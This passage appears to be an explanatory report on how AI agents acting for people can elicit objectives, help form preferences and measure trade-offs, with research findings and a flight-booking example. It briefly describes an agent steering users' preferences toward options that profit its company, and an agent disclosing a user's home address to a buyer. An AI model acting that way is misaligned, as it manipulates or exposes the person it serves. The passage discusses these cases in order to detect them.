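An agent could also write the list itself. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in six organizational decisions and compared its lists with those that decision analysts had published. They rated each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median rating was 6.25 for how understandable the objectives were, but 2.75 for completeness. A list for evacuating large buildings left out the effect on friends and relatives, and one for self-driving vehicles left out speed and comfort. When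 the researchers gave the model step-by-step advice on finding objectives and then criticized its first attempt, the lists became shorter and better.

Keeney looked at two of the original lists and called them "better than most individuals could create", but added that nobody should use them unchanged to compare options, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025). GPT-4o Mini is far behind current models, so the scores are little evidence of what an agent could do now. Simon and Siebert also avoided personal decisions, because people's tastes differ and there is no expert list to compare with. That is a reason to treat a model's list as questions for the principal and never as answers. Any list will miss some things, because people recognize them only when they see an option that has them.

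### "Why does that matter?"

Asking a person for more objectives produces clutter as well as discoveries. Keeney separates fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which they want because they lead to something else. Bond and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn more in order to earn a higher salary. Learning is a means objective for that person, but it would be a fundamental objective for someone who enjoys knowing things. The agent therefore can't tell from the wording alone which kind of objective a person has listed.

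The agent can ask "Why does that matter?" about each thing the principal asks for. Suppose they want a nonstop flight. If the reason is that nonstop flights are quicker, a fast connection might do as well. If an airline once lost their suitcase between planes, they want to arrive with their luggage, and carrying it on board would solve the problem. If they are frightened of takeoffs, they need a nonstop flight.

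If the agent skips this question, it can count the same benefit twice. Suppose the principal from before, who gives price a weight of 0.6 and journey time 0.4, doesn't care about refunds. Flight A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Flight B is nonstop and A has two stops, so if the agent adds "few stops" with a weight of 0.3, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6. But the principal wanted fewer stops only to save time, and the agent had already given B credit for that. The arithmetic is the same as when the agent learned about the refund, but this time the addition causes a mistake instead of correcting one.

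Means objectives are still worth keeping because they suggest options. If a principal wants to land the night before a meeting and explains that they want to be rested for it, the agent has a reason to look at later meetings and at hotels near the airport. Bond and colleagues describe a hypothetical list of 30 objectives, of which 19 help in thinking of alternatives and only 5 are used in the final comparison.

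The agent also has to know when to stop asking why. If it keeps asking, most answers eventually lead to "because I want to be happy", which doesn't favor either flight. A reasonable rule is to stop when the principal names something they want for its own sake in this decision, as long as the available options still differ on it.

### What people are most likely to leave out

The experiments measure how many objectives people miss, but an interviewer also needs to know which kinds people tend to miss. No study ranks kinds of value by how often people fail to mention them, so the table is a judgment about which kinds to ask about first. For some of them, there is almost no evidence.

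| What may be missing | Evidence that people leave it out | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Things outside the first category that came to mind | Fair | "So far this is all about the ticket. What about the days on either side of the flight?" |
| Things the principal takes for granted, including what they already own | Weak | "What do you already have or have already booked that this needs to fit with?" |
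| Effects on other people | Weak | "Who else will this affect, and what would they want?" |
| Long-run and rare outcomes | Indirect | "Suppose that in six months you regret this booking. What went wrong?" |
| The manner in which the agent gets the result | Anecdotes | "Is there any way of getting this price that you'd be unhappy about?" |
| Preferences the principal is embarrassed to state | None from these studies | "Is there anything I should avoid? You don't have to give a reason." |

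The best evidence for the first kind is that nearly half of the poster buyers blamed narrow thinking. Bond and colleagues also returned to their 2008 data and sorted each master list into four categories. If categories had no influence, people should have come up with the same share of their relevant objectives in each one, so the MBA students should have produced 1.84 objectives in their best category and 1.36 in their worst. They produced 2.60 and 0.58. This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers identified each student's best and worst categories after seeing the results. Even a student who remembered objectives at random would have had a best and a worst category, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could account for much of the gap.

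People rarely mention what they expect a listener to know already. One of the poster buyers wrote that they "didn't think about the obvious things". In Anthropic's Project Deal, one buyer ended up with a snowboard they already owned. A human assistant who had seen the buyer's garage would have known about the first one, but an agent may not know that the principal has already bought a return ticket, or that "home" now means a different city. The principal can easily fill these gaps by letting the agent check a calendar or past orders.

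The evidence on how people consider others comes from the Seagate interviews, in which nine of the 12 executives named an objective for employees but only one named any for society, although Keeney's prompts covered it. People can think carefully about some of those affected and overlook others, so "Who else?" is worth asking even after the principal has mentioned their family. But interviews with 12 executives about their company can't show how often a traveler forgets that a 6 a.m. departure means a partner has to drive to the airport at 4.

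For long-run outcomes, Bond and colleagues rely on research by Trope and Liberman. They report that people often consider either the near or the distant future and neglect the other. They also cite work that found people overlook some possible outcomes. Neither line of research asked people to list objectives, but both plausibly apply to an interview, especially for something like a refund, which has value to the principal only if the trip falls through.

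The students in the experiments were deciding for themselves, so none of the experiments examined how someone else carries out a decision. That question arises only when an agent acts for a person. The Muse user whose agent gave his address to a buyer presumably wanted to sell the item, and would never have thought to list "don't tell strangers where I live" as an objective of the sale. Other people may not want their agent to bluff, plead hardship, or send a fourth message to a small hotel.

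The experiments also don't show how to draw out what people are embarrassed to mention. They were about posters, degrees and careers, and a master list can only reveal something if its author thought to include it and the reader is willing to tick it. A principal may need a wider seat, be afraid of small planes, or want to avoid a town where a former spouse lives. The agent shouldn't ask "Why does that matter?" about such things. It will sometimes choose worse without the reason, but it should accept an unexplained rule if the principal would otherwise keep the rule private.

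Few principals would put up with all six questions before a $20 purchase. They make more sense before the first task of a given kind, or before an expensive one, and the agent can reuse many of the answers.

### What a longer interview buys

Instead of using these prompts, an agent could talk to the principal for longer and hope that everything comes up. The best evidence on long interviews comes from studies of simulated respondents, in which a language model reads about a real person and tries to answer questions as that person would.

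For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. The first version of the paper became known for the figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers after two weeks, which is different from giving the right answer 85% of the time. Simulations that knew only demographic facts, such as age and gender, reached about 70% by the same measure.

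The current version of the paper, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the plain match rates:

| What the prediction used | Match with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
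| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A two-hour interview scored nine points higher than demographic facts alone, while a paragraph people wrote about themselves scored no higher. That fits the earlier finding that people leave a lot out when they write about themselves without being asked questions. But a questionnaire did as well as the interview. Everyone was interviewed for the full two hours, so the comparison can't show what the second hour added.

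Participants also played economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help simulations predict these choices. The average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographic facts and 0.29 for those that had both the interview and the survey answers. When people played again after two weeks, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. This is discouraging for a personal agent, which has to predict choices more often than opinions.

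Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found the same weakness when they looked at choices directly. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open-ended questions on subjects such as fears, boundaries and the meaning of their lives, and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, most of which asked them to choose between courses of action. GPT-5 predicted those answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time.

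Su and colleagues had another model examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews contained related material, but mostly general remarks that could support several options. In a separate check, a model looked at 782 pairings of a person with a question, without seeing the person's answer. It found only 9 in which the transcript included an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the question.

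Longer transcripts covered more of the questions, but people who supplied more relevant material were no easier to predict. Follow-ups tailored to a person's answers also did no better than four fixed ones that everyone received (40.2% against 39.4% among the 26 people who answered both kinds).

The study is small, and its results rule out only improvements of more than about three points. The dilemmas may also have been nearly impossible to predict. They included five pairs of questions that posed the same trade-off in different words, and participants took the same side in both only a third of the time. Unlike Park and colleagues, Su and colleagues didn't repeat the questions later, so we can't know how high a perfect interviewer could have scored. They also didn't test everyday purchases, where people may be more consistent.

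Other recent studies have had broadly similar results. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 marketing study by Deng and others in which simulations based on adaptive AI interviews were no more accurate than those based on fixed questionnaires. *InterviewSim* (2026), which built simulations from published interviews, found that the benefit depended on how the model used the transcript and on who judged the result. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) is an apparent exception. It found that longer biographies made simulated characters more consistent, but the characters were invented, so their accuracy could not be checked against real people.

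If an interview doesn't cover something, the model relies on its own assumptions. In the small number of cases where GPT-5 had cited suitable evidence and still reasoned badly, it tended to predict that people would follow the rules, avoid conflict and honor every obligation. The participants had more often been pragmatic or walked away. A personal agent with the same tendency might pay a fee that the person it acts for would have disputed.

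The subject of the questions seems to matter more than their number. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the decisions the model will have to make, and questions about what people did in the past instead of what they believe in. Their four fixed follow-ups partly followed this advice. One asked about a time when money or other people's expectations had forced a compromise. The follow-ups didn't improve the predictions, so the researchers conclude that such questions must resemble the decision more closely. Nobody has yet shown how close the resemblance needs to be.

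An hour of questions about the principal's life might establish that they are cautious, but a cautious person could choose either of the two flights. They might pay $250 more for a ticket they can cancel, or they might refuse to spend the extra money. Asking what they did the last time a trip fell through takes a minute, and the answer is much more likely to point to one of the flights.

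## Helping people form preferences they do not yet have

Someone who has never canceled a trip can't tell an interviewer how they handled a past cancellation, and they may have no view on refundable tickets. The same is true of far more serious decisions. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, in *Making Better Decisions*, describe patients newly diagnosed with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, who must choose between two courses of chemotherapy. One typically lasts six months, with a session every two weeks. The other lasts three months but is more intense, with weekly sessions and possible long-term effects. Patients can understand a question about duration and intensity, but those who have never had chemotherapy have little to base an answer on.

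An interviewer who presses for an answer will usually get one, but it may be close to a guess. The interviewer can instead help the person learn enough to form a view. This takes more than asking questions, and it gives the interviewer some influence over that view.

### Questions, examples and explanations

Most AI agents ask clarifying questions when a request is vague. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that this works only if the user knows the answers. They propose CoPref, a model of a user who starts with views on a few features of a product and forms others during the conversation. It sorts features into three categories from information economics, where economists use them to describe whether buyers can judge a product's quality before buying it, only after using it, or not even then. CoPref uses them to describe what people need before they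 can say what they want.

| Kind of feature | What the person needs | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The latest acceptable arrival time |
| Experience | Examples to react to | How long a layover they can stand |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether to accept a self-transfer |

(In a self-transfer, the traveler holds separate tickets for the two flights. If the first is late and they miss the second, they usually have to buy a new ticket.)

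CoPref represents the user's views at turn *t* as S_t, the set of features on which they have a preference so far. After each message from the agent, S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ U_t, where U_t contains the features that the agent has just raised in a suitable way. For example, if the user doesn't know what a self-transfer is, asking "Do you mind a self-transfer?" leaves the set unchanged, but explaining the term adds that feature to it.

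Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas with 25 people, who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants saw a question and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then saw the question again. Nobody answered all ten questions directly, although 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. Examples led to a preference in 85% of the cases where people asked for them, and explanations in 75%. Different people found different features difficult, and gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so a designer can't rely on a fixed list of things to explain.

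The percentages count any answer that people typed on the second try, whether or not the preference would last or lead to a better sweater. The study also counts an immediate answer as an existing preference, though some people may have made theirs up on the spot.

### Agents that search well and explain little

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, movies or books to simulated users. Each domain has 100 users modeled on real customers. Each user's target is the last item the real customer bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalog and writes a report recommending five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed by then. The main score, team accuracy, is the share of users who pick their target.

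Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it had the user's full preferences from the start, and 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. Much of the difficulty comes from features for which asking the user isn't enough. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when users could answer any question, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. None of the five models scored above 56% in any domain, and the best score for books was 20%.

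The 56% was GPT-5.2's score for clothes. The target was among its five recommendations for 65 of the 100 users, so the other 35 never saw it. Another nine saw the target but chose something else. Users may make this second kind of mistake because the agent's report omits or misstates the features that set the target apart, or because they have no view on those features, so several items look equally good.

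To separate the two, the researchers reran the final choice with complete descriptions of every item, and then with the user's full preferences as well. Complete descriptions significantly helped gpt-oss-120b, an open-source model, and slightly helped two others. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, missing preferences explained most of the gap. With both complete descriptions and full preferences, users found the target more often than the agent did with its first recommendation.

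The conversations show why so few preferences formed. None of the models explained technical features without being asked, even though their instructions summarized the three categories. They showed many examples but often described them by features the user had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a request for more detail brought nothing new. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. Access to users' past ratings didn't help either of the two models that had it; if anything, their scores fell. But when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with ones that listed every feature, its team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

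All five models are now out of date, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents. The benchmark is public, so a designer can run a newer agent on it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark, simulates shoppers with messier preferences. Some come up only during the conversation, some cannot be met by any available product, and some allow a less satisfying second choice.

### What simulated users can't test

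CoShop's users are in some ways easier to help than people. They form a preference after one suitable example or explanation, never forget it, and can take in a list of every feature in the catalog, which few shoppers would read. But they are harder to please, because each will accept only one of more than 26,000 items, while a person might be happy with several. The software that identifies which features an agent has asked about was right only 74% of the time, so some good questions probably earned no credit.

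The researchers also had to infer from each customer's history which features that customer would find difficult. A feature counted as a search feature if the customer had chosen it more often than its share of the catalog would predict, an experience feature if they had chosen it at about the expected rate, and a credence feature if they had chosen it less often. Oddly, all 100 fashion shoppers needed examples before they could say whether they wanted something waterproof, and all 100 readers needed an explanation before they could have a view on a book's author. About a quarter of the relevant features were credence features for the average fashion shopper, but credence features were rare for the people in the sweater study.

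A deeper limit is that the target item fixes all of the user's preferences in advance. If the target is a wool sweater, any explanation of fabrics, however slanted, leads the user to want wool. CoPref users therefore don't construct preferences in the full sense, and an agent can't mislead them about what they want. A high score on CoShop would show that an agent can inform people, but not that it does so fairly.

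### A building code for interviewers

Payne and colleagues intended their "building code" to guard against the faults that arise when people construct a preference. They add that the right guidelines depend on whether the answers will be used to predict behavior or to design something. A sales forecaster wants to know what hurried shoppers will do in the store. A personal agent has less reason to reproduce hurried choices, since the principal would probably prefer a choice they still endorse after some thought.

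The steps below apply this idea to an interview. They also draw on the criteria for a good survey that Gregory and colleagues had set out earlier, and on *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, in which Anderson and Clemen began to put the code into practice.

1. Let the principal practice on a decision that doesn't matter, then on a familiar one.
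2. Find out what matters to them, and describe the options in those terms.
3. Supply any missing experience or knowledge with examples or an explanation.
4. Let them compare options in their own terms before asking for a dollar figure.
5. Show them a conflict between two things they want, and ask them to choose.
6. Accept "I don't know", and never record it as "I don't care".

Practice lets people learn the method before they have to use it on their own decision. In Anderson and Clemen's procedure, people first apply values they are given to unrelated tasks, then practice on a familiar decision, and then turn to the real one. Anderson and Clemen tried this with two managers of oyster habitats, hoping to prevent the prominence effect, in which people give too much weight to whatever seems most important. The managers' answers appeared to be free of it, but two people are a very small sample.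 When an agent is booking a flight, the principal would probably tolerate at most one practice question about a past trip.

Gregory and colleagues complain that even detailed survey booklets describe options by listing facts, without first establishing which attributes matter to people. Airline websites similarly give the aircraft type and the airport code, when a traveler may want to know whether they will get any sleep.

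People can also hold strong values that they have never converted into money. Gregory and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. On average, the first group judged a death from alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as the standard, and the second group 0.89 times. Taken literally, the first group valued that death at $910,000 and the second at $8,900. Yet the two groups agreed closely about how the causes compared with one another. An interviewer who looked only at the dollar figures would have missed this agreement and recorded a number that depended mostly on the standard given in the question.

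People who refuse to answer can also have strong values. In another study that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of people either declined to say what they would pay for cleaner air or said zero, even though they reported on other scales that they valued it highly.

The case for showing people a conflict between their goals comes partly from medicine. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, the median importance rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Two ratings of 10 can't help a doctor decide whether to recommend a treatment that extends life but causes pain. A traveler who rates both price and comfort at 10 gives an agent the same problem.

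Helping people form preferences seems to do some good. *Clarifying Values*, a review of randomized medical trials, covers 43 methods for helping patients work out what matters to them. Explicit methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about four percentage points, and patients also felt less torn about their decisions. Methods that scored treatments on several criteria did best at matching decisions to values. The improvement is modest, and someone booking a flight has less reason to make the effort than a patient facing a serious treatment.

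### How a new preference settles

An agent that has helped a principal form a preference also needs to know whether the preference will last, and the principal may not be able to tell. In Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment, students chose between unpleasant noises, reported how sure they were of each choice, and later divided 100 points among the ten noises. Students who had begun with easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who had begun with real trade-offs, but their choices matched the points they later gave less closely.

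The evidence on matching is weaker than the evidence on confidence. The groups' total numbers of contradictions didn't differ significantly in the planned comparisons, but over the 45 choices, contradictions fell significantly in every group except the one that had begun with trade-offs, perhaps because those students had already done most of their learning.

Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that students mistook the ease of the questions for knowledge of their own tastes. Once the students became confident, their confidence was hard to change. An agent that opens with an easy question, such as "Would you like this flight, or the same one for $50 more?", could leave the principal sure of their preferences without teaching them anything.

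One round of hard choices isn't enough either. In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's studies, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens, with three on offer each time. They chose faster as they went on, and the share of choices that contradicted their later ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings about 67% of the time, so these preferences were still far from settled. Some of the contradictions may have come from the switch from choosing to rating.

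Even a settled preference can change. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer drinkers who start with light, sweet beers and come to like bitter ones. These drinkers have acquired a new taste rather than become more precise about an old preference. An agent should therefore record when a new preference was formed and ask about it again once the principal has more experience.

### Is this help or steering?

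An agent can influence what the principal ends up wanting by choosing which features to explain and which flights to show. Suppose a company earns more from expensive tickets. Its agent could truthfully describe every drawback of a long layover without mentioning what the $250 saved would buy at the destination, and the principal would probably still feel well advised.

An agent also influences the choice by saying nothing. A principal who has never heard of self-transfers, for example, may choose by price alone and end up stranded. A fair standard for the agent's influence is whether the principal would have reached the same view with help from someone else who knew the facts.

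One way to check whether examples are influencing people's preferences is to vary how they are presented. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, cite the principle that a preference between things should depend only on the features of those things. A company could prepare two sets of examples with the same facts, one presenting long layovers favorably and the other unfavorably, and give each set to a random half of its users. If the two halves form different preferences, the presentation is influencing them. In an ordinary interview, the agent should show each principal both presentations, because it can't start over with someone who has already heard one.

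This test can miss an omission common to both sets. If neither set mentions self-transfers, the two halves may agree perfectly and both be badly informed. Balance can also mislead when the facts strongly favor one side. A self-transfer is a bad idea for someone flying to a wedding that starts three hours after they land, and listing an equal number of points for and against it would hide that.

An agent can also check a preference by waiting and asking again. Simon et al. measured how people felt about features of a job before they chose between jobs, at the moment of decision, and after a delay. As people moved toward one job, their preferences shifted to support it, then later returned to where they had started. An agent that records preferences at the moment of decision may therefore save a temporary exaggeration. Asking again the next day about different flights could reveal this.

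But the delay test doesn't separate steering from other causes. In the job experiment, people's preferences shifted because they were making a decision, with no salesperson pushing them, so a preference that fades may have come from deciding rather than from steering. A preference that lasts may still rest on a false belief, such as that airlines always rebook people who miss a self-transfer. People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it. Waiting until the next day may mean losing the fare.

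A company can also look for patterns across its users. If people who formed their preferences with the agent's help favor the options that earn the company most, and people who already knew what they wanted don't, the company has reason to investigate. The difference alone doesn't prove there is a problem, because experienced travelers may want different things for good reasons.

### A conversation about layovers

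Suppose the principal has only ever flown nonstop and must choose between Flight A, which has two layovers, and Flight B, which is nonstop. The agent asks, "What's the longest layover you'd accept?" and the principal answers, "No idea. Three hours?"

The principal was plainly guessing, so the agent explains the tradeoffs instead of recording three hours as a limit and rejecting Flight A. It says that both of A's connections are on one ticket, so the airline should rebook the principal if a delay makes them miss one. It also says that a shorter layover means less waiting but a greater risk of missing the next flight.

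Then the agent gives examples. "Flight A's first layover is 70 minutes. The second layover is five hours and 20 minutes, starting at 11 p.m., when most of the shops will be closed. You'd save $250 over flying nonstop." The principal thinks about it and says, "I could sit around for five hours in the afternoon, but I don't want to do it at night."

The principal did not have this preference a minute earlier. The agent first asked about the length of the layover, but the time of day bothers the principal.

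The agent now offers a hard choice between two flights and says that it has invented them. Both take 15 hours and have one five-hour layover. One costs $560 and stops in the afternoon, and the other costs $520 and stops overnight. The principal chooses the afternoon stop. The agent records that the principal would pay $40 to avoid an overnight layover but doesn't mind a long one in the daytime. It also notes that the principal has never had a layover and formed this view today.

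The detail about closed shops may have influenced the principal's answer. If the fare allows, the agent can ask again the next morning and present the advantages first: "There's a flight with an overnight layover that would save you $40, and the airport has a quiet room with reclining chairs. Would you want it?" If the principal still says no, the agent has more reason to rely on the preference. If they say yes, it should show them both descriptions together and let them decide. If they take Flight A and sleep soundly through the second layover, the agent should ask whether to delete the entry.

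## Measuring trade-offs and attitudes to risk

In the conversation about layovers, the agent learned that the principal would pay $40 to avoid spending the night in an airport. A figure like that is much more useful for choosing flights than "price is very important to me", which most people would say whether they had $300 or $3,000 to spend.

### Why "How important is price?" has no usable answer

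*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who says that salary is their most important goal but wouldn't accept a worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks, then worth about two dollars. The person meant what they said about salary, but they had a much larger difference in pay in mind.

How much price matters also depends on the range of fares. It matters a great deal if tickets run from $400 to $4,000, and hardly at all if they are all within $5 of each other. An interviewer who asks how important price is therefore has to specify which difference in price they mean.

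Decision analysis makes trade-offs explicit with a weighted sum called the additive value model, V = Σ wᵢvᵢ. Each score vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level in an objective's range to 1 at the best, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each weight represents how much it is worth to go from the worst level of that objective to the best, compared with doing the same for the others, so the weight has to change if the range does.

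### Swing weighting, step by step

Swing weighting gets its name from those moves from worst to best. For the two flights, it goes like this:

1. Choose a worst and a best level for each objective. Price runs from $900 to $400, journey time from 19 hours to 9, and the ticket is either nonrefundable or refundable. These ranges are wider than the two flights require, so the agent can reuse the weights when other flights turn up.
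2. Ask the principal to imagine the worst flight: $900, 19 hours and no refund.
3. Ask which one thing they would move to its best level first. The principal chooses the ten-hour saving, which gets 100 points.
4. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth by comparison. The principal gives 80 points to the $500 saving and 20 to the refund.
5. Divide by the total of 200 points. The weights are 0.5 for time, 0.4 for price and 0.1 for refundability.

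The agent then scores the flights. Flight A's $450 fare is nine-tenths of the way from $900 to $400, so it scores 0.9 on price.

| | Weight | Flight A's score | Flight B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ($450 or $700) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Journey time (18 or 10 hours) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Refundable (no or yes) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Flight B has the highest score by a comfortable margin. The weights also imply a price for time. An hour is a tenth of the time range, so it is worth 0.5/10 = 0.05. A dollar is worth 0.4/500 = 0.0008. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $62.50 an hour, and the same method values the refund at $125. The agent should tell the principal these prices, because people can recognize a silly hourly price much more easily than a silly weight.

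The dollar figures also help check the points, because people often use points to express little more than a ranking. Pöyhönen found that the numbers depend on where the method starts. If it starts with the least important objective at 10 points, a person might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If it starts with the most important one at 100, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. Both answers rank the objectives the same way, but the top objective's weight is 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

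The scores above also assume that every hour saved is worth the same. The agent can test this by asking for a midpoint, a method explained by Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The midpoint is the journey time for which a cut from 19 hours to that time is worth as much as a further cut to 9 hours. An answer of 14 hours fits the assumption. A principal who finds the last few hours of a long journey the worst might say 16, and the totals would then be about 0.44 and 0.72. Flight B still has the higher total, so this answer wouldn't change the booking.

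### When the range changes and the weights don't

Suppose the principal's next search finds fares only between $400 and $650, and they again give 80 points to price, 100 to time and 20 to the refund. A dollar is now worth 0.4/250 = 0.0016, so an hour appears to be worth $31.25, half as much as before. The figure fell because the principal gave a $250 saving the same points they had given a $500 saving, even though they feel the same about time.

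The consistent answer would have been 40 points for price. The weights would then be 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, and an hour would again be worth $62.50. With the wrong weights, the agent would turn down a flight that costs $200 more and saves four hours, even though this principal would pay $50 to save an hour.

People often make this mistake. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted their weights to a new range less than the theory requires. It introduced an index that is 1 when someone adjusts fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index averaged 0.34 in the 1993 study and that people typically made about half the necessary adjustment. In the flight example, someone who made half the adjustment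 would lower price from 80 points to 60 instead of 40, and an hour would seem to be worth about $42.

The form of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods, and Monat gives the index for each:

| Method | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Rating importance directly | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
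| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Even an index of 0.62 can be too low. In Monat's example, a buyer is choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and the cheapest car is the worst, or tied for worst, on everything else. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100 and the buyer doesn't adjust the weights, the cheapest car scores 7.0 out of 10 and the best one 3.0. With an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. An agent could easily make the same mistake with three nearly identical fares.

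Monat's remedy is to fix the range in advance. The interviewer asks the buyer for an excellent price and a terrible one, and uses those as the ends of the scale whatever is on offer. Monat tested this with 42 university students and staff, combining the fixed ranges with plain ratings of importance and comparing the results with those from swing weights on narrow ranges. One car was better than another on everything except price, as it cost $100 more. The fixed-range method ranked the better car higher for every participant, while swing weights ranked it lower for six of them. Two-thirds of the participants also preferred rating importance to judging swings.

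Monat designed these cases to expose the weakness of narrow ranges, so they don't show how often that weakness matters. Plain importance ratings also cause a new problem. Participants' idea of a terrible price varied from $22,000 to $60,000. If two people give price the same weight but one has a range three times as wide, each dollar counts a third as much for that person, though neither said it should.

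A personal agent can avoid both problems by keeping the fixed range and asking about swings across it, as in the flight example. Monat objects that this counts the range twice. But the score only shows where a fare falls within the range, so the agent still needs to know how much the whole range matters to the person.

### One objective or several?

Weights also depend on how finely the agent divides the objectives. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives broken down into three to six attributes. People gave more weight to the objectives described in more detail.

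Pöyhönen reports a later experiment in which people gave two objectives nearly equal average weights, 0.53 and 0.47, when they weighted each as a whole. When one objective was presented as two parts and the other as four, the weights of the parts added up to 0.36 and 0.64 respectively.

One explanation, modelled in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007), is that people start by giving everything on the list equal weight and then don't move far enough toward what they really think. Suppose our principal moves only halfway. With price, time and refundability on the list, their weights would be 0.37, 0.42 and 0.22, and an hour would seem to be worth about $57. If the agent then split journey time into five hours of flying and five of waiting, each with a true weight of 0.25, the two would get 0.50 together, price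 would drop to 0.325, and an hour would seem to be worth about $77.

This is awkward for an interviewer who has just encouraged the principal to double their list of objectives. A principal who lists "less time in the air", "shorter layovers" and "home before dark" may have named one concern three times. The agent should group such items before asking for weights.

Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, report that the bias has appeared even among people told to avoid it, although Pöyhönen found in small groups that learning about the method could reduce it. Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real decisions about energy and the environment. In only five had people divided every main objective into the same number of parts, so the conditions for the bias are common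 outside the laboratory.

The agent can't subtract a standard correction either. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over a large group don't describe any individual. One participant in the experiment above was almost perfectly consistent, giving two whole objectives weights of 0.23 and 0.77 and giving their parts weights that added up to 0.21 and 0.79. For others, splitting an objective lowered its weight. With a single principal, it is better to ask about the whole and the parts separately and discuss any large difference.

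### Asking for the exchange itself

Trade-off questions did best on range sensitivity, probably because they make people compare one amount with another. In the classic procedure, which Sun and colleagues describe, the interviewer adjusts one of two options until the person likes them equally. The agent might say, "One flight costs $400 and takes 19 hours. Another costs $900. How short would the second flight have to be for you to like them equally?"

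A principal with the weights above would say 11 hours. At that point the two flights have equal value, so w_price = w_time × v_time(11), or 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.8.

People tend to start from 19 hours and work down, and they may stop too soon. If the principal stops at 13, an hour appears to be worth $83 instead of $62.50. Sun and colleagues tested for this anchoring with 336 people making a decision about apartments. The weights changed depending on which objective people had to adjust. Adding a second set of questions, built around the least important objective instead of the most important one, reduced the bias.

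Decision analysts also use even swaps, a method that needs no weights. The interviewer changes how well an option does on one objective and asks the person what change on another would exactly make up for it. The interviewer chooses swaps that make the options equal on one objective after another, so that the person can ignore those objectives.

The agent first asks, "Suppose Flight B weren't refundable. How much cheaper would it have to be for you to like it just as much?" The principal says $125. The agent can now replace B with an equally attractive flight that costs $575, takes ten hours and isn't refundable. Flight A isn't refundable either, so the agent can ignore refundability when comparing the two.

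Next, the agent asks how much more Flight A could cost if it also took ten hours. If the principal says $500 more, A is equivalent to a $950 flight that otherwise matches Flight B. B costs $575, so it is the better choice.

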